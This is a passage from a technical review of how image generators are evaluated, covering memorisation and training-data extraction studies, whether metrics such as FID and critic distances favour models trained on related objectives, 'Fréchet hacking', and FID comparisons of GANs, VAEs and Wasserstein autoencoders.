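Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues (2025), in *PALATE*, compare the distances to the test and training images directly:

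$$\mathrm{PALATE}=\frac{D_{\text{test}}}{D_{\text{test}}+D_{\text{train}}}$$

Each $D$ is a squared MMD between features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The formula uses only generated images that are close enough to real ones. A generator equally far from both sets scores 0.5, and a perfect copier scores close to 1. The kernel is three times narrower than the one used to measure quality, which makes the score more sensitive to images whose features nearly match those of a training image.

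Unlike AuthPct and $C_T$, PALATE changed when the team swapped the training and test images. Across CIFAR-10 generators, it had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of copies found by the calibrated distance. However, the 13 generators' scores differed very little, ranging from 0.5000 to 0.5018.

Dziarmaga and colleagues also average PALATE with a measure of quality. This combined score worsened steadily as they mixed more training images into a generator's sample. Among actual CIFAR-10 generators, though, those with better combined scores tended to copy more, because quality varied much more than PALATE did.

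### Memorised images that ordinary samples do not show

All of these scores use a generator's normal output, but a model can store training images that rarely appear in that output. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, studied generators that build an image from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. They gave each model the beginning of a training image's sequence and checked whether the model completed it. With only 5,000 generations, they recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30, a model with 2.1 billion parameters. The same method recovered 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H.

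They also tested whether an attacker could tell which images a model had trained on. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best attack identified 94.57% of an autoregressive model's training images, while comparable attacks on diffusion models identified 6.38%. The autoregressive models leaked far more about their training data than diffusion models with similar FIDs.

Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, altered the parts of image autoregressive models that memorised the most. This greatly reduced the number of training images an attacker could extract and had little effect on the quality of the generated images.

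## Do the metrics favour models trained on similar objectives?

Some metrics do. Likelihood strongly favours a model trained to maximise it over a GAN with the same architecture. An independent critic does not reliably favour GANs trained with its own objective over other GANs, but it may favour GANs over models trained without a critic. FID can favour generators that learned from an ImageNet classifier. Most generators do not train on FID itself, which makes it seem neutral, but researchers have recently found a practical way to do so.

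### Why training on a measure helps a model score well on it

No generator matches real images perfectly, and the training objective determines which errors remain. Suppose a generator devotes a share $t$ of its capacity to layout and the rest to texture, which leaves a layout error of $(1-t)^2$ and a texture error of $t^2$. If the objective gives layout a weight of 0.9 and texture a weight of 0.1, the best choice is $t=0.9$, which produces good layouts and poor texture. If the weights are swapped, the best choice is $t=0.1$.

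The first generator scores 0.09 on the first objective and the second generator scores 0.73, where lower is better. The second objective reverses the two scores. A metric that weights the two objectives equally would give both generators 0.41.

The same holds for any measure $D$ of the gap between two distributions. Let $\mathcal Q$ be all the distributions that one architecture can produce, and let $q_D$ be the one that minimises $D$. Then, by definition,

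$$D(p,q_D)\le D(p,q)\quad\text{for every } q\in\mathcal Q$$

A model trained to minimise $D$ scores at least as well as any other model when $D$ is also the metric, provided that training finds the minimum, the metric exactly matches the training measure, and both models have the same architecture. These conditions held at least approximately when Nowozin and colleagues fitted single Gaussians under different divergences, and each divergence favoured the model trained on it. Any of the three conditions can fail with image generators.

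### One network trained in two ways

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, trained the same network once by maximum likelihood and once as a WGAN. A Real NVP is a generator made of invertible steps. Anyone can run it backwards from an image $x$ to the noise vector $z$ that produces it, which gives an exact density:

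$$\log q(x)=\log P_Z(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z}\right|,\qquad x=G(z)$$

The determinant measures how much the generator stretches the space around $z$, and stretching lowers the density. Researchers can therefore compute the likelihood of a Real NVP trained as a WGAN, which they can't do for an ordinary GAN.

Danihelka and colleagues reported negative log-likelihood on 32 by 32 pixel CelebA faces in bits per dimension, or bits per colour value, where lower is better. A uniform model, which assigns every image the same probability, scores 8 because each colour value has 256 levels. The model trained on likelihood scored 4.27 on validation images. The WGAN scored above 8, so it gave real faces a lower density than the uniform model did.

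All 19,867 validation images had low densities, so a few unusual photographs did not cause this result. GAN training based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence also gave extremely poor likelihoods, so the problem was not specific to the WGAN.

Yet the faces looked more coherent after WGAN training than after likelihood training. The difference was clearest with the smallest of three networks, which had 7 invertible steps instead of 19. After likelihood training, it produced patches that made sense locally but did not combine into a face. The researchers judged this by eye, without a panel of raters.

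They attribute the WGAN's poor likelihood to a distribution with almost no spread in many directions. On their own samples, the WGAN averaged −1.12 bits per dimension and the likelihood-trained network averaged 4.35. The WGAN's figure can be negative because a density can exceed 1. These averages would result if each colour value varied independently over about half a grey level for the WGAN and about 20 grey levels for the other network.

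A flat distribution can be disastrous for likelihood and almost invisible to the eye. Suppose that along one direction in image space, real images vary with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels and generated ones with a standard deviation of 0.02. Compared with a model that has the right width, the average log-likelihood of real images falls by

$$\frac{2^2}{2\cdot0.02^2}-\frac12-\log 100\approx4{,}995\text{ nats}$$

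That is about 2.3 bits per dimension from a single direction out of 3,072. The Wasserstein-1 distance along the same direction is about 1.6 grey levels, so the WGAN objective penalises the error very little.

Danihelka and colleagues also ran the networks backwards on validation images to recover the noise vectors. The standard deviations of the first two noise values should have been 1. They were 1.06 and 1.03 in the likelihood-trained network, but 3.95 and 8.96 in the WGAN. The WGAN could reproduce real photographs, as any invertible network can, but many of them required noise values that it would almost never draw.

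Training the smallest network on both objectives at once gave more coherent faces than likelihood training alone. The likelihood was not much worse, so coherent faces did not require a terrible one. The WGAN had not corrected the errors that lower likelihood, largely because its objective gave them little weight.

This is strong evidence that likelihood favours models trained on likelihood, but not that an independent critic favours GANs to the same degree. Danihelka and colleagues also scored their generators with an independent critic, but they only compared scores between networks trained with the same method.

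### Do GANs win under their own critic?

Im, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs with Divergences Proposed for Training*, tested whether a GAN has an advantage when the metric uses its own training formula. They compared the original GAN, a Wasserstein GAN and a least-squares GAN, whose discriminator tries to output 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones:

$$\max_D\;-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[(D(x)-1)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_Z}\big[D(G(z))^2\big]$$

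If the two distributions are identical, the best discriminator always outputs 0.5 and the value is −0.5. A discriminator that separates them perfectly gives a value of 0, so a lower value indicates a better generator.

Im and colleagues then scored each generator with independent critics, using each formula in turn. These are the results for CIFAR-10 and bedroom photographs, with lower values better throughout:

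| Generator | Wasserstein critic, CIFAR-10 | Least-squares critic, CIFAR-10 | Wasserstein critic, bedrooms | Least-squares critic, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | 8.84 | −0.041 | 3.79 | −0.146 |
| Least-squares GAN | **7.10** | **−0.054** | 3.37 | −0.173 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 9.88 | −0.042 | **2.92** | **−0.206** |

On each dataset, both critics ranked the same model first. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein critic even ranked the Wasserstein GAN last. The Inception score and FID also ranked the least-squares GAN first on CIFAR-10, though both used a network trained on that dataset instead of Inception. On MNIST, a critic with the original GAN's formula also ranked the least-squares GAN first. Only MMD differed, ranking the Wasserstein GAN first on all three datasets.

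Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The CIFAR-10 values for the Wasserstein critic are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations between 2 and 3.4, and the differences between the GANs were not statistically significant. On bedrooms, Wasserstein critics trained with 300 and with 90,000 validation images agreed only 55% of the time, compared with 88% for least-squares critics. The least-squares critic found significant differences between the GANs, but it ranked the least-squares GAN best on CIFAR-10, as we would expect if the metric favoured models trained with its own formula. The bedroom result is evidence against such a bias, but the bedroom table has only one value per GAN and no measure of variation.

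A second comparison, of GANs from a public code collection, gives clearer evidence. On MNIST, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty scored worse under the Wasserstein critic than the original GAN did (0.731 against 0.481, where lower is better), even though it was trained on the critic's own formula. The standard deviations were 0.02 or less, so chance does not explain the gap.

Poor training may explain this. All the GANs in that comparison received one discriminator update per generator update, whereas Danihelka and colleagues usually gave their Wasserstein GAN's critic five. If the Wasserstein GAN in the comparison never came close to minimising its own objective, the inequality above does not apply to it.

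### Why the two results can both be right

In all three GAN types that Im and colleagues compared, a convolutional network (the critic) learns to detect differences between real and generated images, and the generator learns to remove them. The types differ only in the formula that turns the critic's outputs into a training signal. Likelihood training has no critic and penalises every mismatch in density, including those a convolutional network would not detect. The two studies therefore do not conflict, because switching between critic formulas is a much smaller change than replacing the critic with likelihood.

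Two further results suggest that the critic matters more than the formula. In the Real NVP experiments, deeper networks trained by likelihood got better values from the independent critic, but the 7-step and 19-step networks trained as WGANs scored about the same. Both WGANs had trained against critics with the same architecture, and Danihelka and colleagues thought this architecture had a major influence on the results.

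Im and colleagues also varied the sizes of the two networks in a least-squares GAN for CIFAR-10. Under the Wasserstein critic, the GAN scored 343 with a large generator and a small discriminator, and 12.8 with a small generator and a large discriminator. The GAN with the large discriminator did produce better images, but the size of the gap may reflect the metric favouring similar training, since the large discriminator and the evaluation critic had the same layer widths.

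The close match between critics and human preferences mentioned earlier comes from this study. Five volunteers chose the more realistic of two sets of CIFAR-10 images, and the Wasserstein critic agreed with them most often:

| Metric | Pairs on which it agreed with the volunteers |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein critic | 128 of 131 |
| Least-squares critic | 122 of 131 |
| Inception score | 113 of 131 |
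| MMD | 109 of 131 |

This is good evidence that critics can judge the realism of GAN images. The test did not include FID or VAEs, and Im and colleagues left VAEs for future work. A critic whose scores match human judgements on 128 pairs of GAN samples could still underrate a VAE, for example by penalising a faint blur that people hardly mind. The same doubt applies to the CNN divergence, which ranked a WGAN-GP above PixelCNN++ and a VAE on CIFAR-10.

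To settle this question, researchers would need to repeat the Real NVP experiment with human raters and with critics of several architectures. If the WGAN-trained network had a larger lead under every critic than in the human ratings, that would be evidence of an unfair advantage.

### Is FID neutral?

FID may not compare standard GANs, VAEs and WAEs fairly, even though none of them trains on the Fréchet distance, because its features come from Inception, a network trained to recognise ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that FIDs based on Inception's class scores were almost perfectly correlated with ordinary FIDs across training snapshots of one type of GAN. Inception computes those scores in one linear step from the same 2,048 features that ordinary FID uses.

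This matters most for datasets unlike ImageNet. ImageNet has no class for faces, so Inception labels FFHQ portraits with whatever else it detects, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". A generator needs roughly the right mix of these incidental features to get a low FID.

The researchers first tested this by changing only which generated images they kept. They counted how often each label was the top prediction across 50,000 real images, then sampled from StyleGAN2 and discarded any image whose label had already reached its count among the real images. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets. When they used CLIP features instead of Inception features, the Fréchet distance fell by only 0.3% to 2.1%.

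They then looked for the selection with the lowest possible FID. They generated a pool of images, usually 250,000, and gave image $i$, with features $f_i$, a weight $w_i\ge0$. The weights changed the mean and covariance in the FID formula:

$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \Sigma_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\mu_g(w))(f_i-\mu_g(w))^\top}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Gradient descent adjusted the weights to minimise FID while the generator stayed the same. The researchers used the final weights as probabilities and drew a new sample from the pool:

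| Dataset | FID, random sample | FID, weighted sample | Change in FID | Change in CLIP-based distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

A two-thirds improvement in FID would normally count as a major advance, but the new samples did not look clearly better. Images with high weights contained visible flaws about as often as images with low weights. KID, which uses the same features, also fell by between 87% and 96%, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

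Matching only the few most likely labels of each image produced much of the improvement in FID. As a control, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues matched labels from the middle of Inception's ranking instead, and FID fell far less. The top-ranked classes evidently have a disproportionate influence on FID.

The weights came from minimising FID directly, which researchers don't normally do when they choose samples. The experiment shows how far FID can fall without much visible improvement, but not how often this happens by accident.

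Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also studied an accidental case, Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Such a discriminator responds to many of the same features as Inception and can train the generator to reproduce them. They compared it with a StyleGAN2 that had a similar FID and coverage of the real data on FFHQ. Projected FastGAN's faces had more distortions, and its CLIP-based distance was much worse. In an earlier study, human raters had also judged its faces less realistic than StyleGAN2's, despite its excellent FID.

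The two GANs also differ in architecture, so this comparison does not prove that the pretrained discriminator caused the misleading FID. But the explanation fits the sampling experiments, in which scores based on a second ImageNet classifier moved with FID much more than scores based on CLIP did. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend checking any FID gain from a pretrained discriminator with features from a network that did not learn from ImageNet labels, though they do not object to using such discriminators. They still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run and usually informative for comparing different settings of one model.

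### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

The plainest way to gain an advantage on FID is to train on it. This was long impractical, because a good estimate needs about 50,000 images and a training step can usually handle only around a thousand. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by carrying the statistics over from earlier steps. In their preferred version, a running average stores the mean feature vector $\mu$ and the average product of the features, $M=\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$:

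$$\mu\leftarrow\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M\leftarrow\beta M+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma_g=M-\mu\mu^\top$$

With $\beta=0.999$, the averages draw on roughly the last thousand batches. The loss is the Fréchet distance between these statistics and those of the real images, but only the current batch of 1,024 images affects the gradient.

The experiment started from a one-step ImageNet generator with an FID of 3.31. Estimating the distance from single batches worsened the FID to 3.84, while using the running average lowered it to 0.81, well below the 1.68 of real validation photographs. The generated images were then closer to the training set in mean and covariance than the validation photographs were, even though people could still tell generated images from real ones.

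The same method works with any feature extractor, so Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the generator on each of five extractors. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The table gives each copy's Fréchet distance in every feature space, divided by the distance for real validation photographs, so lower values are better.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP |
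|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 |
| Inception | **0.48** | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | **0.34** | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | **2.11** | 10.88 | 16.92 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | **1.11** | 14.44 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | **3.61** |

In every column, the copy trained on features from that column's extractor scores best, as in the experiment with single Gaussians. All the copies had the same architecture and starting weights, so the choice of features explains the advantage.

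In the table, training on Inception also improved the distance in all the other feature spaces, though often only slightly. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP made the Inception distance worse. The SigLIP copy has a very high Inception score but the worst FID of all (7.71), yet Yang and colleagues saw better object structure in its images than in those of the copy with an FID of 0.81.

They relate the pattern to architecture, since Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks and the other three are transformers. Another possible explanation is that the ConvNeXt version they used was also trained on ImageNet labels, so it may share Inception's sensitivity to the classes. That would match the sampling experiments, in which the score based on another ImageNet classifier improved along with FID.

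CLIP offers a partial check because none of the copies trained on it. The original generator's CLIP distance was 23.3 times that of real photographs. Training on Inception lowered the ratio to 21.1, on MAE to 13.2 and on SigLIP to 10.8. SigLIP's result could be partly due to its similarity to CLIP, which also learned from images and text. But MAE learned without text, and training on it still lowered the ratio far more than training on Inception did.

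Human evidence on this point is limited. In the preference study, 17 participants cast 2,929 votes and preferred the fine-tuned generators to the originals. But all of the fine-tuned generators had trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together, so the study supports the training method without testing whether people prefer the SigLIP copy to the Inception copy.

Yang and colleagues deliberately tried to exploit the Inception metrics by raising the learning rate a hundredfold. The resulting Inception score of 660 and FID of 2.09 were both better than the original generator's, but the images had clear artefacts and unnatural colours.

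### Adversarial training against fixed features

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (August 2026) gave the name "Fréchet hacking" to improvements in a Fréchet distance that do not improve the images. They left the same generator's weights unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to every image. The noise was clearly visible, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56.

The same thing happened in ordinary training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of fine-tuning another generator on Inception features, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%, so a metric that uses the training features would have shown steady improvement.

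Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to features that stay fixed. A generator can keep errors that a fixed extractor does not detect, because nothing in the loss penalises them. Their method, AdvFD, adds an extractor that changes during training. It alternates between two steps:

1. Update the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in the fixed feature spaces and in the changing one.
2. Freeze the generator and update the changing extractor to increase the distance between real and generated images.

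This resembles a GAN, but the extractor gives each image a feature vector instead of a single number.

The second step has an easy way to cheat. Multiplying every feature by $c$ multiplies the Fréchet distance by $c^2$, so the extractor could increase the distance without finding any new difference. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues rescale the features $\psi(x)$ using the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ of the real images' features:

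$$\bar\psi(x)=(\Sigma_r+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}\,(\psi(x)-\mu_r)$$

Here $\epsilon=0.001$ keeps the calculation stable when some features barely vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both sets and the means differ by 0.5, so the distance is 0.25. Multiplying the feature by 10 would raise the distance to 25, but dividing it by its new standard deviation in the real images, 10, brings the distance back to almost exactly 0.25. Without this rescaling, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

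The main test used SigLIP, Inception and MAE as the fixed extractors. ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP took no part in training and served as a check. The last column averages the distances in those three spaces, again relative to real validation photographs:

| Fine-tuning method | FID | Average for the three unused extractors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed extractors | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| Fixed extractors, longer training | 1.71 | 8.63 |
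| Fixed extractors plus another frozen one | 1.62 | 8.71 |
| Fixed extractors plus a critic for image patches | 0.90 | 8.90 |
| AdvFD | **0.79** | **6.03** |

AdvFD's better FID is weak evidence by itself, because Inception is one of the fixed extractors and the changing extractor starts from Inception's weights. The improvement in the last column is more convincing. Neither longer training nor an extra frozen extractor produced it, so it isn't explained by added computation or more features. The patch critic improved FID but worsened the average for the unused extractors, so adding an adversary does not necessarily correct the errors that other metrics measure.

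The gain also depended on the generator. The average for the unused extractors fell from 5.46 to 3.20 for a larger model of the same type, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 for the largest version of the generator family in Yang and colleagues' five-extractor experiment. Gao and colleagues also show sample images with cleaner textures and fewer artefacts, though selected samples are weaker evidence than a blind comparison by human raters.

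## How do GANs, VAEs and Wasserstein autoencoders rank under each metric?

On FID, a well-tuned GAN usually ranks first, Wasserstein autoencoders second and VAEs last. On a Wasserstein distance between pixels, both kinds of autoencoder can rank ahead of GANs. The order among GANs varies between studies, partly because it depends on how many settings the researchers tried. Most of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2021. GANs and autoencoders are now often used as parts of larger systems, where the autoencoders are evaluated with a separate score.

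### Five scores for five generators

Chen, Telgarsky and colleagues scored a WGAN, a WGAN-GP, a VAE, a WAE and a generator trained by their own method. Their method alternates between two steps. First, the semi-discrete solver assigns every generated image to a training image. Then the method adjusts the generator's weights so that the same noise vector produces an image closer to the assigned one. Fitting the generator to a single assignment, without alternating, gave much worse digits.

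They chose the scores because each leans a different way:

- **Two neural-net distances**, one from a critic with weights clipped at ±0.01 and one from a critic with a gradient penalty. These favour the WGANs, which train against such critics.
- **The Wasserstein-1 distance**, computed with their solver from absolute pixel differences. This favours the WAE and their own generator, which they trained on the same cost.
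- **The Inception score and FID**. The researchers considered these neutral, but they require labelled data or a pretrained network.

Inception is poorly suited to handwritten digits, so the MNIST scores use labels and features from a small classifier trained for the purpose, which has 99.1% test accuracy. With this classifier, the highest possible Inception score is 10, and the FIDs are comparable only with each other.

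These are the results against the MNIST training set when every generator is a DCGAN, a standard convolutional design. Lower is better except for the Inception score.

| Generator | Clipped critic | Gradient-penalty critic | Wasserstein distance | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.11 | 4.69 | 125.63 | 7.02 | 27.64 |
| WGAN-GP | **0.08** | **0.83** | 93.61 | 8.65 | 4.65 |
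| VAE | 0.48 | 3.68 | 106.63 | 6.96 | 42.10 |
| WAE | 0.18 | 3.29 | 90.96 | 8.35 | 12.28 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.10 | 2.28 | **70.13** | **9.54** | **3.76** |

Five generators make ten pairs, and all five scores agree on six of them. The WAE beats the VAE on every score, for example, and WGAN-GP always beats the WGAN. The other four pairs are:

- **WGAN and VAE.** The WGAN wins on the clipped critic and FID, and barely on the Inception score. The VAE wins on the gradient-penalty critic and the Wasserstein distance.
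- **WGAN and WAE.** Only the clipped critic prefers the WGAN.
- **WGAN-GP and WAE.** Only the Wasserstein distance prefers the WAE, by less than 3%.
- **WGAN-GP and the new method.** Both critics prefer WGAN-GP, and the other three scores prefer the new method.

Much of this fits the expectation that models score better under metrics related to their training objective. The WGAN was trained against a clipped critic, and it ranks third under a clipped critic but last under the critic with a gradient penalty. A related objective did not guarantee a good score, though, because the WGAN's objective approximates a Wasserstein distance, yet its Wasserstein distance is the worst of the five models. When Chen and colleagues switched to simpler, fully connected generators, their own method had the best result on all five scores, including those from both critics.

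The Inception score and FID rank the five generators in the same order. Both scores are computed with the same digit classifier, so their agreement is weaker evidence for that ranking than agreement between independent metrics would be.

The generators also ranked in the same order on each distance when compared with MNIST's 10,000 test digits. However, WGAN-GP's distance under the gradient-penalty critic doubled, from 0.83 to 1.66, while the other four generators' distances rose by 12% or less. Part of WGAN-GP's lead may have come from fitting the particular digits in the training set. The table gives one value per generator and score and doesn't show variation between runs, so small gaps such as 0.10 against 0.11 mean little.

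### Thin-8 and CIFAR-10

Thin-8, the set of large handwritten eights, has only one class, so there is no meaningful classifier for it. That leaves three scores. For the convolutional generators they were:

| Generator | Clipped critic | Gradient-penalty critic | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 3.10 | 157.84 | 2481 |
| WGAN-GP | 3.04 | 79.47 | 1909 |
| VAE | 3.02 | 81.38 | 1820 |
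| WAE | 3.11 | 88.04 | 1950 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | **2.92** | **47.59** | **923** |

The clipped critic barely separates the generators, even though the largest Wasserstein distance is 2.7 times the smallest. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the clipping, which limits what the critic can detect.

They also remark that the GANs had the largest distances but the best-looking digits. Their results only partly support this. With fully connected generators, the GANs' distances were clearly the largest, but the new method's digits looked better than WGAN-GP's. With convolutional generators, WGAN-GP's digits looked slightly better, but its distances were close to those of the VAE and the WAE, though its Wasserstein distance was still twice the new method's.

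All 1,585 eights went into training, so there were no held-out images to measure against. A generator could have lowered its distance partly by reproducing training digits.

On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein distance was 655 for the new method, 745 for the VAE and 849 for WGAN-GP. The new method and the VAE both produced blurry images, but the new method's objects were identifiable, while the VAE's were harder to identify. The ranking by Wasserstein distance therefore matched a viewer's ranking of these two, but WGAN-GP came last even though its images were sharper.

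### Do GANs buy sharpness by leaving things out?

On CelebA, Chen and colleagues' generator, trained on the Wasserstein distance, produced less varied images than a GAN. This counts against their suspicion that such training favours coverage over sharpness, while GANs do the reverse by dropping some groups of images.

The MNIST scores don't fit well either. The Inception score can't exceed the number of labels that appear in the predictions, so a sample missing two digits could score at most 8. WGAN-GP scored 8.65, so it cannot have dropped two digits entirely, though it could still have missed some ways of writing the digits.

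Lucic and colleagues built a dataset on which coverage is easier to measure. It consists of greyscale pictures of triangles, and a program can estimate how far any image is from the nearest true triangle. Precision is the share of 1,024 generated images that lie close to a triangle. Recall is the share of test triangles that the generator can closely reproduce, which the researchers found by searching for the best noise vector. They combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into the score

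$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which is high only if both are high. Two of the GANs, the WGAN and the non-saturating GAN (the original GAN with a generator loss that gives stronger gradients early in training), achieved high precision and high recall. The VAE did poorly. So GANs can be accurate without leaving much out, at least on a simple task. The low $F_1$ does not reveal whether the VAE lacked precision or recall, and the study did not include a generator trained directly on the Wasserstein distance.

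Missing groups do increase the Wasserstein distance, as the conjecture says, but this explains coverage and not blur. Pixel costs are lower for averaged images, which explains the blur more directly and also fits the average-looking CelebA faces. Nobody measured coverage on CIFAR-10, where the rankings by Wasserstein distance and by eye differed most.

### Wasserstein autoencoders on faces

Tolstikhin and colleagues compared their two kinds of WAE with a VAE on CelebA. All three had 64-dimensional codes and similar convolutional networks. FID came from 10,000 images:

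| Source of images | FID | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 63 | 0.003 |
| WAE-MMD | 55 | 0.006 |
| WAE-GAN | 42 | 0.006 |
| Real photographs | 2 | 0.02 |

To measure sharpness, they converted each image to greyscale and replaced every pixel $x$ with

$$x_{\text{up}}+x_{\text{down}}+x_{\text{left}}+x_{\text{right}}-4x$$

The result is zero wherever brightness is constant or changes steadily, and large at an edge. The sharpness of an image is the variance of these values. The table gives the average sharpness over 1,000 images.

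Both WAEs were twice as sharp as the VAE but still much less sharp than real photographs. Their sharpness scores were equal, so sharper edges cannot explain why WAE-GAN's FID was 13 lower than WAE-MMD's. Noise can also produce a high sharpness score. If every pixel is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the filtered values have variance $(1+1+1+1+16)\sigma^2=20\sigma^2$. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly equal, which keeps this variance low, so pure static would score higher than any photograph of similar contrast.

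A single published FID also settles little, because the VAE's score varies between studies. On CelebA with 64-dimensional codes, the VAE scored 63 in this comparison, 66.9 in one of Asperti and colleagues' experiments and 85.7 in Lucic and colleagues' study.

### Tuning and luck

Lucic and colleagues gave seven kinds of GAN and a VAE the same chance to do well. For each model and dataset they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the one with the best FID. They then trained that version 50 more times from different random starting weights. Apart from one GAN whose discriminator had to be an autoencoder, all the GANs shared one architecture. The means and standard deviations for three of the GANs and the VAE, without outlier runs, were:

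| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing. The VAE had the worst FID of all eight models on all four datasets, so its low rank does not depend on one team's choices.

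The order among the GANs differs between the two studies. On MNIST, the WGAN beat WGAN-GP by a wide margin in one study (6.7 against 20.3), while Chen and colleagues found the reverse (27.64 against 4.65). The studies used different feature extractors, so only the order is comparable. They also differed in architecture and tuning. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate for each method, so the WGAN's low rank in their table may partly reflect settings that didn't suit it.

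A larger search can also make a worse method look better. Suppose 5% of the possible settings for method A reach an FID below 30, but only 2% for method B. Then 10 attempts with A find such a setting with probability $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$, while 50 attempts with B find one with probability $1-0.98^{50}\approx64\%$. Lucic and colleagues saw this effect in their data and recommend reporting how the best FID varies with the number of attempts. The same number of attempts can also take different amounts of computation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a training step took 47 milliseconds for WGAN-GP and about 7 for a VAE or a WAE.

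### Can a classifier learn from the images?

A generator can also be useful without looking good. Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018), in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones*, measured how well generated images can replace real ones as training data:

1. Train one generator for each class, or a single conditional generator for all of them.
2. Generate a labelled dataset with equal numbers of images per class.
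3. Train a classifier on the generated images alone.
4. Test it on real images that the generator never saw.

They repeated this with eight random seeds. These are some of the classifiers' accuracies on Fashion-MNIST:

| Training images | Best of 8 seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| GAN | **84.4%** | 67.8% |
| VAE | 81.9% | **80.8%** |
| Conditional GAN | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The GAN leads on its best run but is well behind the VAE on average, because some of its training runs failed. Lesort and colleagues repeated the test with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which involves no randomness, to check that the variation came from the generators and not the classifiers. The results varied about as much as before.

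Classifiers trained on the VAE's samples performed well and reliably, yet its FID was poor, probably because blur harms classifier training less than it worsens FID: a blurred shirt still has the outline of a shirt. The Inception score was unhelpful because it ranked the models quite differently on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and could rate the WGAN far above real images. Both the Inception score and FID used features from a classifier trained on the dataset being tested.

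Lesort and colleagues concede that this test also has a flaw, since a generator that stored the training set would beat every model they tried.

### What these models do now

GANs still generate images on their own, but they no longer lead on ImageNet. At 512 by 512 pixels, the best GAN listed in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has an FID of 2.41, compared with 1.13 for the paper's own diffusion model.

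Autoencoders have become a standard component of diffusion models. In latent diffusion, an encoder first compresses each training image into a code. The VAE in Stable Diffusion, for example, turns the 196,608 colour values of a 256 by 256 pixel image into 4,096 numbers. A diffusion model learns to generate new codes, and the decoder turns them into pictures.

These autoencoders are trained with a discriminator, as GANs are. The training loss for Stable Diffusion's VAE adds a discriminator term and LPIPS, a distance between two images in the features of a pretrained network, to the usual KL penalty and squared pixel error. Zheng and colleagues replace the VAE's encoder with a frozen network such as DINOv2 and train only the decoder, again with LPIPS and a discriminator.

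One recent autoencoder, DM-VAE, still uses the idea behind WAEs. It trains its codes as a whole to match a chosen distribution, though by a different technique.

The top FID scores on ImageNet are now so close that the way class labels are sampled can change the ranking. Some researchers generate exactly 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, and others draw 50,000 labels at random. Zheng and colleagues found that generating equal numbers per class lowers FID by about 0.1. With random labels and guidance, their model scored 1.28, behind a competing model's 1.26. With equal numbers per class, it scored 1.13, ahead of the competitor's 1.15.

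### Good reconstruction, poor generation

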